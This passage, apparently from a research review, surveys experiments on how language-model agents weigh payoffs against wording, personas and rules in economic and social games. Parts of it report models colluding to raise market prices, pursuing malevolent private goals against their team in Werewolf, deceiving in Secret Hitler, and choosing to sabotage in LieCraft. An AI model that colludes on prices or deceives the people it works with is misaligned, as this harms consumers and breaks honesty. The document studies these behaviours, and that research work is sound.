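| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

At the two smallest scales, where no penalty was greater than 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. At the larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when called cooperative, and the persona made almost no difference to GPT-5.4 Nano. Over the whole experiment, Qwen cooperated 80 percent of the time when called selfish and 7 percent when called cooperative.

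Given a gap that large, Qwen seems to have followed its persona rather than ignored it, but connected it to the wrong move. The researchers think the story is the most likely reason, because a suspect under interrogation can cooperate with their accomplice or with the police. A model that took "cooperative" to mean helpful to the police would betray its partner, which is defecting in the payoff table.

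A model could also mistake the penalties for rewards. In the prompt, the moves are called Option A and Option B. If both players choose A, each gets 6, and if both choose B, each gets 2. If they differ, the one who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 10. Since these are penalties, A is the better choice against either move (6 instead of 10, and 0 instead of 2), so choosing A is defecting. If a model reads the numbers as rewards, B is better against either move (10 instead of 6, and 2 instead of 0), but both players do better if both choose A than if both choose B. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the moves have swapped roles. A selfish player who made this mistake would choose B, and the researchers would record it as cooperating.

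The Arabic and Chinese prompts make this mistake easy because they describe the numbers as penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward. The researchers inherited this inconsistency from an earlier set of prompts and kept it so that their results would be comparable. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) also mixed up rewards and penalties in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, which described a smaller rescaling test by many of the same researchers, with three models and three scales. They list the payoffs from the same table as T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, which is the order for rewards, but call Option B cooperation, which is right only for penalties.

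Neither misreading explains why the persona's effect depended on the scale. The researchers suggest one possible reason, which is that the story and the persona stay the same when the penalties shrink, so they may have more influence when the numbers are tiny. If the story makes "cooperative" suggest helping the police, smaller numbers should push every model towards the reversed result. The data fit this prediction, including those from a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which the researchers report separately because Google had marked it as a preview. That model cooperated more under the cooperative persona at every scale, but the gap was narrower at the two smallest scales, at 58 points compared with 68.

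The researchers checked that the recorded penalties matched the players' moves, but not that the models understood the dilemma. A few comprehension questions, such as which option gives you the lower penalty if the other player chooses A, would have helped to show whether they did. Without them, the figures for "cooperation" may partly measure confusion about which move is which. Such confusion would not explain the finding about scale, unless the size of the numbers affected how confused the models were. The story and the wording of the goal were the same at all ten scales within each language, so a confused model should have made the same choices at every scale.

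### The same payoffs in another story

Researchers can also keep the payoffs the same and change the story around them. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, combined four games with five stories and ran each combination 300 times with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMa-2. The stories were a summit between heads of state, a meeting of two chief executives, talks between industry leaders about environmental commitments, a conversation between colleagues competing for a promotion, and two friends trying to reach a compromise.

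The four games differ in how they rank the payoffs T, R, P and S:

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best move for a selfish player |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | The opposite of the other player's move |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | The same as the other player's move |
| Prisoner's delight | R > T > S > P | Cooperate |

This design lets us compare the effect of the game with the effect of the story. The game mattered more for GPT-4 and, by a smaller margin, for LLaMa-2. The story mattered more for GPT-3.5, but neither explained much of that model's behaviour. It mostly defected, even in the prisoner's delight, where a selfish player has no reason to defect. In Lorè and Heydari's statistical model, the most influential single factor scored 0.016 for GPT-3.5 and 0.186 for GPT-4.

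GPT-4 generally cooperated in the stag hunt and the prisoner's delight and defected in the other two games. It seems to have looked mainly at whether mutual cooperation paid more than exploiting the other player. This rule is cruder than working out best responses, but it still depends on the payoffs. With the story about friends, GPT-4 cooperated in every game regardless of the payoffs. It cited the long-term value of friendship in its explanations, although the prompt described a game with no future interaction.

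Whether this counts as oversensitivity depends on what the payoffs cover. If the points already include everything that matters to the player, including the friendship, GPT-4 was wrong to count the friendship again. A prompt that only lists points and mentions a friend doesn't make clear whether they do. People also play differently when the same game has a different name, and most would find it odd to treat a friend exactly like a business rival.

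*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) used many more stories, with smaller differences between them. It covered seven tasks from experimental economics, each with 40 retellings. ChatGPT wrote most of the retellings, and people wrote two for each task. In one retelling of the dictator game, the money is a surprise performance bonus, and in another it is left over from a research project's budget. The recipient, the possible choices and the sums stay the same.

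They tested whether a rule that predicts a model's choices in some retellings also works in another. They drew the payoffs at random, for example a sum between $250 and $2,000 in the dictator game, and recorded the model's choices. They then fitted a simple equation to data from several retellings to predict the choice from the payoffs alone. They fitted another to data from a retelling they had left out, and used both equations to predict fresh choices in that retelling. If the story makes no difference, the two equations should give much the same predictions.

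To compare them, Dong and colleagues sorted the predictions into up to 20 ranges and counted how often each range occurred together with each actual choice. They measured the difference as

TV = ½ Σ |P − Q|

where P and Q are the frequencies under the two equations and the sum runs over all combinations of range and choice. This quantity, the total variation distance, is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For four models (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two sizes of Llama 3.1), the average was 0.349. The table gives the average for each task and the change when the prompt asked the models to reason step by step before answering.

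| Task | Average distance | Change with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two lotteries | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Guessing a fraction of the group's average | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Games with a two-by-two payoff table | 0.20 | −0.27 |
| Public goods game | 0.46 | −0.07 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.48 | +0.09 |
| Dictator game | 0.53 | +0.01 |
| Trust game | 0.53 | −0.04 |

The story mattered least in the choice between lotteries, which involves no other person, and most in games about sharing, trust and contributing to a group. Reasoning cut the distance by about 80 percent with explicit payoff tables, but in the ultimatum game it made the models' choices depend more on the story. Their written reasoning in that game was mostly about fairness, and what seems fair may depend on whether the story is about a research grant or the royalties from a book.

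The average of 0.349 probably makes the problem look bigger than it is, because the distance shows that the predictions fall into different ranges but not how far apart those ranges are. The typical prediction error was only about 3 percent larger with the equation from the other retellings than with the one fitted to the retelling itself, and about 1 percent larger when the models reasoned. In a separate analysis, knowing which retelling a model had read explained an extra 7.6 percent of the variation in its choices without reasoning and 3.4 percent with it. The story clearly affects these models, but on average it doesn't outweigh the payoffs. The effect in that analysis was largest in games with a payoff table when the models answered at once, where the retelling explained an extra 18 percent.

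Dong and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, on three of the seven tasks. Its distances were 0.05 for lotteries, 0.13 for guessing a fraction of the average and 0.05 for payoff tables, close to the best of the other models. In the games with payoff tables, 99.5 percent of its choices were moves a player could make in some equilibrium, compared with 64 to 85 percent for the other models when they answered immediately. Similarly, *Do Language Models Mix?* found that models that reasoned first were stable across twelve wordings. But Dong and colleagues did not test DeepSeek-R1 on the four social games, where the other models were least consistent, so it is unclear how far its advantage extends.

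They also draw a conclusion about alignment, meaning whether a model acts as the person relying on it would want. If that person cares only about the payoffs, and there is a single best way to act for each set of payoffs, then a model that always acts that way must behave identically in every retelling. The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends mainly on the first condition. An employer might reasonably want an assistant to be freer with a personal bonus than with leftover research funds, and a model that treated the two alike would then be making a mistake.

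### A few lines that move prices

In pricing experiments, small differences in wording can affect the prices customers pay. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) simulates a market in which two competing firms each use a language model to set prices. In each period, each model receives both firms' past prices and its own firm's sales, but not the formula that determines demand. It is instructed to maximise its firm's long-term profit. The instructions don't mention collusion, and the models can communicate only through their prices.

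Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that differ only in the last few lines of the opening paragraph. One repeats an instruction found earlier in both prompts, to focus on long-term profit. The other adds that the firm could sell more by lowering its price. Prices rose above the competitive level (the equilibrium price if the firms met only once) under both prompts. They rose further under the prompt that repeated the goal, and the firms' profits came close to what a monopolist who owned both would earn. The results also held in a later test with GPT-5.2 set to reason at length, so this kind of sensitivity isn't confined to old or weak models.

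The wording seems to have worked partly by changing the models' reasoning, since those given the repeated goal wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset a simulation to an earlier point and replaced the model's latest reasoning with a passage from another run that recommended avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices than it had without the replacement. Inserting reasoning about undercutting the competitor lowered prices. This is stronger evidence than a written explanation alone, because the researchers changed the reasoning and measured the effect on prices.

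The models may have had good reason to react. They didn't know how demand worked, so a reminder that lower prices bring more sales could be useful. A repeated market can also have many equilibria. High prices can be stable if each firm expects the other to retaliate against a cut, and low prices can be stable if neither expects the other to keep prices high. Two groups of models with the same goal could therefore end up at different prices because a phrase in the prompt led them to expect different behaviour. Even so, a company that wrote one of these prompts would have no obvious reason to think its wording would raise or lower prices.

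Lu and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with GPT-4o, using prompts adapted from Fish and colleagues. Each firm had a production cost of 1 per unit, and firm 1's sales were

q₁ = 100 · e^(8 − 4p₁) / (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, with the same formula in reverse for firm 2. A firm's profit was its price minus 1, times its sales. In a single round, the equilibrium price is 1.47, while a monopolist who controlled both firms would charge 1.93. One prompt stressed protecting long-run profit. The other encouraged the model to explore and pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales.

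Lu and colleagues tested ordinary GPT-4o and two versions they had trained further on a small set of solved games. One version learned from the choices of a purely selfish player, and the other from those of a player who gives weight to acting as everyone should. The table shows the average price over the last 20 of 300 rounds when each model played against a copy of itself.

| Model | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt | Difference |
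|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.838 | 1.528 | 0.310 |
| Trained on selfish choices | 1.726 | 1.475 | 0.252 |
| Trained on moral choices | 1.639 | 1.436 | 0.203 |

Ordinary GPT-4o changed most. Under the long-run profit prompt, its average price was about 80 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and under the other prompt it was 12 percent of the way. If both firms charged these averages, each would earn about 33 per round under the first prompt and 24.5 under the second. Each prompt had only three runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large and in the same direction that Fish and colleagues found.

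GPT-4o cooperated at nearly the same rate whatever the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, but it changed its prices considerably when Lu and colleagues changed a block of text and left the market alone. The same model can evidently react too little to payoffs and too much to wording. But the tasks were very different. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o had no space to reason and no history to learn from, while in the market it could write out plans and study up to 100 past rounds.

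A fairer comparison would change both the payoffs and the wording in the same market. If the production cost rose from 1 to 1.5, the competitive price would rise from 1.47 to about 1.90. A model that follows its incentives should then charge more under either prompt, and we could compare that increase with the 0.31 difference that came from the wording.

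## When a role or rule conflicts with the payoffs, which wins?

Manoranjan and Gaikwad varied both the payoffs and the wording of the climate policy game in which Qwen2.5-7B's industrialist chose clean production. Its four players each choose between two moves without seeing the others' choices.

| Player | Green move | Other move |
|---|---|---|
| Industrialist | Invest in clean production | Pollute |
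| Government | Regulate | Leave the rules alone |
| Activist | Campaign | Save resources |
| Citizen | Pay more for green products | Buy cheap ones |

Four players each choose between two moves, so there are 16 possible outcomes. In 41 of the researchers' 53 scenarios, everyone making the green move is a Nash equilibrium. In the other 12, everyone polluting is an equilibrium, although it is bad for the group, and everyone making the green move is not. The stories suit the payoffs, so most of these 12 scenarios are about economic emergencies such as hyperinflation or a trade embargo. In a debt crisis, for example, the industrialist's payoff is between 9.5 and 15 for polluting and between −0.5 and 3 for producing cleanly, so it is at least 6.5 higher for polluting, whatever the other three players do.

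The researchers then varied two parts of the prompt. Half the prompts contained a persona, and the rest called each player by a number. Half the prompts also included the full payoff table, which had 16 rows of four payoffs. In the others, the model had to work out the incentives from the story. The same model played all four parts, with a separate prompt for each. They ran each scenario five times, which gave 205 green runs and 60 polluting runs for each model and type of prompt.

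The table gives the percentage of runs in which the four moves formed a Nash equilibrium.

| Scenarios | Model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs shown | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polluting | Qwen-7B | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 | 65.0 |
| Polluting | Qwen-32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Polluting | Llama-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Polluting | Mistral-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
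| Green | Qwen-7B | 95.6 | 97.6 | 95.6 | 52.7 |
| Green | Qwen-32B | 89.3 | 74.6 | 96.1 | 16.6 |
| Green | Llama-8B | 100 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 93.2 |
| Green | Mistral-7B | 100 | 90.2 | 98.0 | 50.2 |

In the polluting scenarios, players with personas almost never reached equilibrium, even when their prompts included the whole payoff table. The two Qwen models reached it often, but only when the researchers both removed the personas and showed the payoffs. Llama-8B and Mistral-7B never did. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas can override explicit incentives.

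### Whose role won?

A run counts as an equilibrium only if all four players make the right move, so one player who stays in role is enough to bring the rate to zero. The activist is the most likely to do this, because its persona begins "You coordinate civil society pressure for ambitious climate action" and the polluting equilibrium requires it not to campaign. The industrialist's role conflicts much less with the payoffs, because its persona already prefers profit. In one printed example, Qwen-7B was given the industrialist persona and the payoff table, and it chose to pollute, citing the payoffs of 15 and 14. Manoranjan and Gaikwad do not report how often each of the four roles followed its payoffs, so the zeros could come from all four players or mainly from one.

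Their breakdown of outcomes suggests that the payoffs did affect players with personas. In the polluting scenarios, when players had only the story, all four made the green move in 28 to 58 percent of runs, depending on the model. When they could see the table, this never happened with any model, and one to three players in each run gave up the green move. Llama-8B and Mistral-7B showed the same change without personas, so their zeros don't mean the payoffs had no effect on them.

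The paper is inconsistent about which equilibrium the Qwen models reached. One table counts every equilibrium they reached in the polluting scenarios as a case of everyone polluting, based only on the scenario type. Other tables list the actual outcomes and include no such cases. Even if the players reached a different equilibrium, each was still making a best response to the others, so the 65 and 90 percent figures are still evidence that payoffs mattered.

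When the researchers removed the persona, they also told each player that it was in a strategic game and should choose "based on the payoff information provided", so the jump to 90 percent could come from the missing character, the new instruction or both. They tested a persona that would help to separate these effects. It kept the character but added that the main objective was to maximise the payoff and that the persona should affect only the style of the reasoning. However, they report the results of seven persona wordings together, as an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes per scenario. This suggests that the wording matters, but it doesn't show whether an instruction to follow the payoffs would have been enough without removing the persona.

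The role did not disappear completely either. Manoranjan and Gaikwad write that labels such as Industrialist stayed in both conditions, and even a numbered player had to choose between moves called "pollute" and "clean". The Qwen models could therefore guess their role, yet they still reached equilibrium. For these models at least, a role's name does not seem enough to override the payoffs.

### Attention to payoffs, or confusion?

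In the green scenarios, showing the payoffs made equilibrium less common. Without personas, Qwen-32B reached equilibrium in 96.1 percent of runs when it had only the story and 16.6 percent when it also had the payoff table. Manoranjan and Gaikwad attribute the drop to the same responsiveness to payoffs that helped the model in the polluting scenarios. They think the story had already led all four players to the green outcome, and attention to the payoffs disrupted that coordination.

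This explanation is incomplete because the green outcome is an equilibrium of those same payoffs. A player who read the table correctly and expected the others to make the green move would have had no reason to do anything else. A switch to a different equilibrium can't explain the drop, since the researchers counted any equilibrium as a success.

Some of the drop comes from scoring four players together. If each player independently makes the right move with probability p, all four do so with probability p⁴. A joint rate of 96.1 percent corresponds to p = 0.99, and a rate of 16.6 percent to p = 0.64. Each player's accuracy therefore falls less than the joint rate does, though 64 percent is not much better than a coin toss.

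The size of the table cannot be the only problem, because Qwen-32B had an equally large table in the polluting scenarios, where a 90 percent success rate requires each player to be right about 97 percent of the time. Those tables may have been easier to read. In the debt crisis, the industrialist's lowest payoff from polluting is more than three times its highest payoff from clean production, so the industrialist doesn't need to predict what anyone else will do.

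Qwen-32B may also have followed a rule of thumb, picking the selfish-looking move whenever it was told that it was in a strategic game. It would then have done well in the polluting scenarios and badly in the green ones, even if the payoffs had little effect on its choices. The published results fit this explanation at least as well as they fit careful reading of the payoffs. Asking each player which move had the higher payoff, given what the others did, would have shown whether it understood the payoff table.

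Llama-8B, which stayed at 93.2 percent in the green scenarios, used a simpler method in one printed example. It compared the average payoff from clean production (10.1) with the average from polluting (−1.8) and chose the higher. This method gives the right answer whenever one move is better in every case, though it isn't equilibrium reasoning.

The reply format probably made the table harder to use. The researchers say their prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning, but a model that followed their printed answer format had to choose an action first and then explain it, in at most 256 tokens (somewhat less than 200 words). Reasoning before answering might have helped, since it made models depend less on the story in Dong and colleagues' games with payoff tables.

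The evidence is also narrow. All four models are small open models from 2024 or slightly earlier, and the game lasts only one round. The 60 polluting runs are 12 scenarios repeated five times, at a setting that makes a model's replies vary little, so they provide less evidence than 60 separate tests would. The frequently quoted finding that over 99 percent of the equilibria reached with personas were green is mostly a result of the design. Players with personas almost never reached any equilibrium in the 12 polluting scenarios, so nearly all the equilibria they reached came from the 41 green ones.

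### Newer models and other kinds of role

Nobody appears to have repeated this design with current frontier models. Related experiments suggest that the result would depend heavily on the model and the persona's details. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) set three moral framings against the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The models differed widely in how often they acted morally and in how much the game, the framing and the other player's behavior affected this.

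A persona can have the opposite of its intended effect, as it did for the "selfish" players who cooperated more in the rescaled prisoner's dilemma. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that a persona's layout matters too. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a partner who always cooperated, players whose persona was laid out as a table earned 1.46 more points per round, on a scale from 0 to 5, than players whose persona was in descriptive form. Players can earn more from such a partner only by defecting more often, so the layout alone made them considerably more selfish.

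The closest test of frontier models is by Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. It has no personas, but it sets a model's assigned payoff against the safety of another agent. The model can do a task of its own and earn 0.35. Alternatively, it can give that up and pay a cost k to reveal a hidden danger to the other agent. If it does, the team earns 1, of which the model receives a share α. Helping therefore raises the model's own payoff only when

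α > 0.35 + k

At a cost of 0.10, for example, the model should help if its share is more than 45 percent. The other agent followed a script, so the model did not have to guess whether its help would be useful. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which three models helped when their share was near the break-even point.

| Model | 0.05 below | At break-even | 0.05 above |
|---|---|---|---|
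| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 69 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 100 | 100 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0 | 3 | 99.8 |

These models responded to a small change in the incentive almost exactly where a selfish player should. Two others, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, helped more than half the time at every level tested. Fable helped in 97.9 percent of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff. Opus helped in 46.3 percent of such decisions, even though it responded sharply near the break-even point.

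Malenfant also checked whether the models could identify which choice had the higher payoff for them, and Fable and Opus did so correctly every time. Their explanations sometimes mentioned the loss and gave the other agent's safety as the reason for accepting it. These results are much better evidence that something outweighed the payoff than the industrialist's rationale, because the check rules out a simple misreading.

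Concern for the other agent may still not fully explain the help. Opus helped only 15 percent of the time when helping cost it 0.05, so it must have helped more often at higher costs. A player who weighed its own loss against the other agent's safety would help less often as the cost rose. Fable also helped much less often when Malenfant replaced the script with free play by both agents. It then helped 55.6 percent of the time when helping had no direct cost and 5.6 percent when it cost 0.15. Help no longer guaranteed success, which could explain some of the difference.

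### A rule that stops being true

A prompt can also conflict with what a model experiences during the game. Psychologists have long studied this conflict in people. They call a verbal description of how actions lead to rewards a "rule", and the actual relation between an action and its reward a "contingency". People who receive instructions tend to adapt less when the rewards change, as Martínez-Carrillo and Ruiz found again in *Rule-based insensitivity to contingencies according to self-reported generalized pliance/tracking* (2026).

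Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, tried this with four models that were at the frontier in January 2026. The models played 80 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly chose which of two opponents to face, Sam or Alex. For the first 40 rounds, one opponent, say Sam, was the better choice. A model had a 70 percent chance of beating Sam, and a 15 percent chance each of tying and losing. The researchers then reversed the odds, so Alex was the better choice for the last 40 rounds.

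The researchers tested each model with and without a rule in the prompt, such as "Sam is not very good at this game". The rule was true for the first 40 rounds and misleading afterwards. They ran both versions with extended reasoning (a setting that lets the model reason at length before it answers) on and off.

All four models adapted less to the change when they had the rule. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast almost always stayed with the original opponent. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 responded more to the new odds, and the researchers describe Claude as flexible. Extended reasoning had a limited effect that varied by model, so it was not a reliable remedy, even though reasoning had helped other models with payoff tables.

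Forty rounds should be enough to notice the change. If the stronger opponent's odds mirror the weaker one's, a model wins 15 percent of rounds against the stronger opponent and loses 70 percent. A loss is then about 4.7 times (70/15) as likely against the stronger opponent as against the weaker one. Three losses in a row to Sam are therefore about 100 times as likely if Sam is now the stronger opponent. A model could reasonably trust the rule over one or two bad results, but not over dozens.

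Even without a misleading rule, models can be slow to adapt when payoffs change. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), three models chose 250 times between two planets that paid out or took away gold. The better planet changed several times, and the prompt warned that this might happen. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash typically took three to seven choices to try the newly better planet, while people took about one. After a loss, these two models switched planets 21 to 24 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for people.

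GPT-5.2 can therefore adapt well within 40 rounds, at least when the prompt warns of changes and doesn't favour either option. This supports Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt's view that the rule caused most of the model's rigidity, as their comparison with rule-free prompts had suggested.

Even the name of an option can act like a rule. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had three models choose repeatedly between options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In one version, they labelled the worst option "Highest" and the best one "Lowest". They scored the models by regret, which here is 0 for always choosing the best option and 1 for always choosing the worst. The table gives the range of regret across three stories: a plain choice between options, a farm and a clothing recommendation service.

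| Model | Regret with random labels | Regret with misleading labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.71 to 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29 to 0.47 | 0.79 to 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.17 to 0.27 |

The misleading labels had a large effect on the two open models and a small one on Gemini. But Gemini did worse with subtler labels. Its regret rose to 0.56 when the labels were items of clothing that seemed to suit the customer but earned the least.

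A model that keeps choosing "Highest" and receives 25 each time has not necessarily ignored its rewards, because it may never have found out that another option gives 75. When Austin and colleagues made all the rewards negative, the models explored much more and relied less on the labels. The rigidity of GPT-5.2 and Grok is harder to explain by a lack of exploration, because they lost repeatedly by staying with Sam, and those losses should have prompted them to try Alex.

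### Competing goals and false beliefs

A persona and a payoff table can give a model two different goals. A model playing an activist who loses points by campaigning may be doing what the prompt asked. Only the researcher can say which goal should come first. The models reached no equilibria in the polluting scenarios, so the payoffs did not fully control their behaviour, but this isn't evidence that they made a mistake.

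In the rock-paper-scissors task, the model's goal is always to win, and the rule is only a claim about how to do that. Once the claim is false, staying with Sam is the wrong answer, so the task is a clearer test of insensitivity than the activist's conflict. The two problems also need different solutions. Adding a sentence giving the payoffs priority might settle the activist's conflict, but it wouldn't help a model that is already trying to win and relies on a false claim about Sam.

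Models from the same developer can handle one conflict well and the other badly. GPT-5.6 Sol followed its assigned payoff almost exactly in Malenfant's experiment, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 often acted against theirs. With the outdated rule, GPT-5.2 was among the most rigid models, while Claude Opus 4.5 adapted. OpenAI's models may stick more closely to what the prompt states, whether that is a payoff or a description of Sam. This is only a guess, because there was just one experiment of each kind and they tested different versions of the models.

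## Does telling a model what to want change what it does?

In Manoranjan and Gaikwad's climate game, the activist had to infer a goal from a description of its job. A prompt can also tell a model directly what to want. Models follow some of these instructions almost every time, but other instructions barely change how they play.

### Greedy, fair and selfless bargainers

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, bargain over $10. They used a version of the ultimatum game in which the proposer could make a new offer after a refusal, for up to five rounds. If the players still had no deal, both got nothing. Each player's prompt described it as greedy, fair or selfless, and the 2,700 games covered every pairing of these characters.

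With each offer, the proposer also picked a strategy from a menu ranging from proposing "very greedily" to "very generously". Greedy proposers opened with one of the two greedy strategies in 896 of 899 games. Fair proposers chose the fair strategy in 848 of 900, and selfless proposers chose a generous one in 740 of 899.

That is close to perfect obedience, but the task was easy. The menu used almost the same words as the character descriptions, so a model playing a greedy character only had to find the option containing "greedily". How the models split the money is a better test. Based on experiments with people, Yadav and colleagues expected greedy proposers to ask for at least 70 percent of the pot. On average, the greedy proposers asked for only 60 to 64 percent.

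Bargaining probably explains part of the gap. A proposer who gets nothing without a deal has good reason to ask for less after a refusal. But greedy proposers' opening offers, made before any refusal, also strayed further from their expected range than fair proposers' offers did from an even split. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training models to be cooperative limits how selfishly they will act, but they tested no models without that training. Selfless proposers missed their expected range by nearly as much as greedy ones. If training is responsible, it seems to pull models towards even splits more than towards generosity.

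The labels can also be misleading. When selfless responders accepted an offer and labelled it "unfavourable", their own share averaged $4.37 out of $10, so they gave up little compared with an even split. The menu did not specify whom the offer was unfavourable to, and some of these models may have used the label for offers that were unfavourable to the proposer.

*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues et al., 2026) used personas that were less direct about how to play. Split or Steal is a prisoner's dilemma in which the players talk before each choice. Each gets 3 points if both split and 1 if both steal. If only one steals, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The researchers wrote 20 short biographies, including those of a car salesman who is always thinking of his own pocket and a primary school teacher who always keeps her word. Four small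 open models played these characters in 15-round games against GPT-4.1 mini, which had no persona and no instructions about when to split.

Both players split in about 74 percent of rounds. As expected, characters described as trusting or principled cooperated most. The group that Leon and colleagues called "analytical", which contained only an emotionally detached character and one who loved risk, stole from a cooperating partner most often, more than even the five characters in the group labelled self-interested. Cooperation also varied by model, with phi4 and Ministral 3 splitting in every round of most of their sessions. Each model played each character only twice, so small differences between characters are unreliable.

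A model has to infer more from a biography than from the word "greedy." The car salesman could steal to gain 5 points right away, or he could split to keep a profitable partnership going. Over 15 rounds, mutual splitting earns 45 points, while constantly stealing from a partner who retaliates earns 19, so a model that cooperates may still be playing a selfish character well.

### Private goals and secret roles

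In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and the others try to find them. The werewolves eliminate someone each night, and each day the whole group votes to eliminate a suspect. Players normally want their team to win. *Objective Misalignment in LLM-based Multi Agent Social Deception Game* (2026) gave some models benevolent, individualistic or malevolent private goals that could conflict with their team's.

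These players often achieved their private goals, and the effects were larger when their role in the game gave them more power. They also adapted their reasoning, conversation and votes to those goals. This is better evidence that they had taken up the goals than success alone, which can come from luck.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026), models did worse with an assigned role. They played Secret Hitler, in which the role calls for deception, unlike the games in which models mislead others without being asked to. With five players, three liberals face a fascist and Hitler, who know each other's identities. In each round, a president nominates a chancellor and everyone votes on the pair. If the vote passes, the president draws three policy cards, discards one and hands the other two to the chancellor, who enacts one. The others see only the enacted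 policy, so a fascist can choose a fascist policy and blame the draw.

Liberals win by enacting five liberal policies or killing Hitler. Fascists win by enacting six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor once three fascist policies are in place. Bauer had five open models play at least 100 games each against four simple bots. The table gives the percentage of games each model won in each role. The figures for people come from games against other people, so they are only a rough comparison.

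| Player | As a liberal | As the fascist | As Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 41 | 24 | 80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28 | 44 | 86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41 | 33 | 85 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 50 | 48 | 86 |
| R1 Distill 70B | 50 | 59 | 97 |
| People | 45 | 58 | 55 |

Four of the five models won fewer than half of their games as the fascist. Bauer scored how much each model's decisions in government helped its own side, and in the fascist roles most models' decisions hurt their side more than they helped it. To test how well the models hid their identity, Bauer had Llama 3.3 70B read the messages and moves after each round and guess the player's role. Its guesses became more accurate as the game went on. Games with a model in them lasted about 8 rounds, compared with 13 for games between people, partly because models approved proposed governments too readily.

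This looks more like a lack of skill than a refusal to play the part. Llama 3.3 70B spoke differently depending on its role. As a fascist it did more to build alliances and compliment other players, while as a liberal it relied more on evidence and logic. Some of the leaks were accidental, because the reasoning models' private reasoning sometimes appeared in the public chat, in some cases after it ran past the length limit. The models were also weak at parts of the game that need no deception. As liberals, only two of the five identified the other players' roles more accurately than random guessing, which would score 37.5 percent.

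Bauer partly blames the failure on training that rewards honesty and cooperation, in which case lack of skill would not be the only cause. The voting figures give this some support. People approved 53 percent of proposed governments, while the models approved between 55 and 95 percent. A model that approves nearly every government while playing a fascist may be following a habit from training instead of its assigned role.

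The same habit makes the high win rates for Hitler hard to interpret. Hitler's best strategy is to act like a friendly liberal until the others elect him chancellor. A model that ignored its role and was just agreeable would do well at this, so even R1 Distill's 97 percent win rate is poor evidence that it was pursuing the role's goal. All five are open models of modest size from 2024 or 2025, so today's strongest models may deceive much better.

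### Letting models choose a side

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) gave models a goal but let them decide whether to deceive anyone. In the game, five players compete for points over three missions. Before each mission, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector. Cooperators earn points by playing cards that help the mission and by correctly accusing a defector at the end. Defectors know everyone's role and earn a bonus if they sabotage the mission without a majority of cooperators accusing one of them. Even five perfect cooperators would appear to sabotage about 9 percent of missions because of bad cards, so a defector can always blame bad luck.

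The researchers presented the game as ten stories with the same rules. In the insurance story, for example, defectors try to deny as many claims as possible, and in the hospital story they secretly move certain patients up the queue. Twelve models played more than 1,000 games. The table shows how often five of the models cooperated, as a percentage.

| Model | Fantasy quest | Insurance | Policing | Hospital | All ten stories |
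|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 99 | 86 | 97 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5 | 12 | 95 | 87 | 79 | 78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 100 | 12 | 36 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 | 23 | 22 | 29 | 20 |

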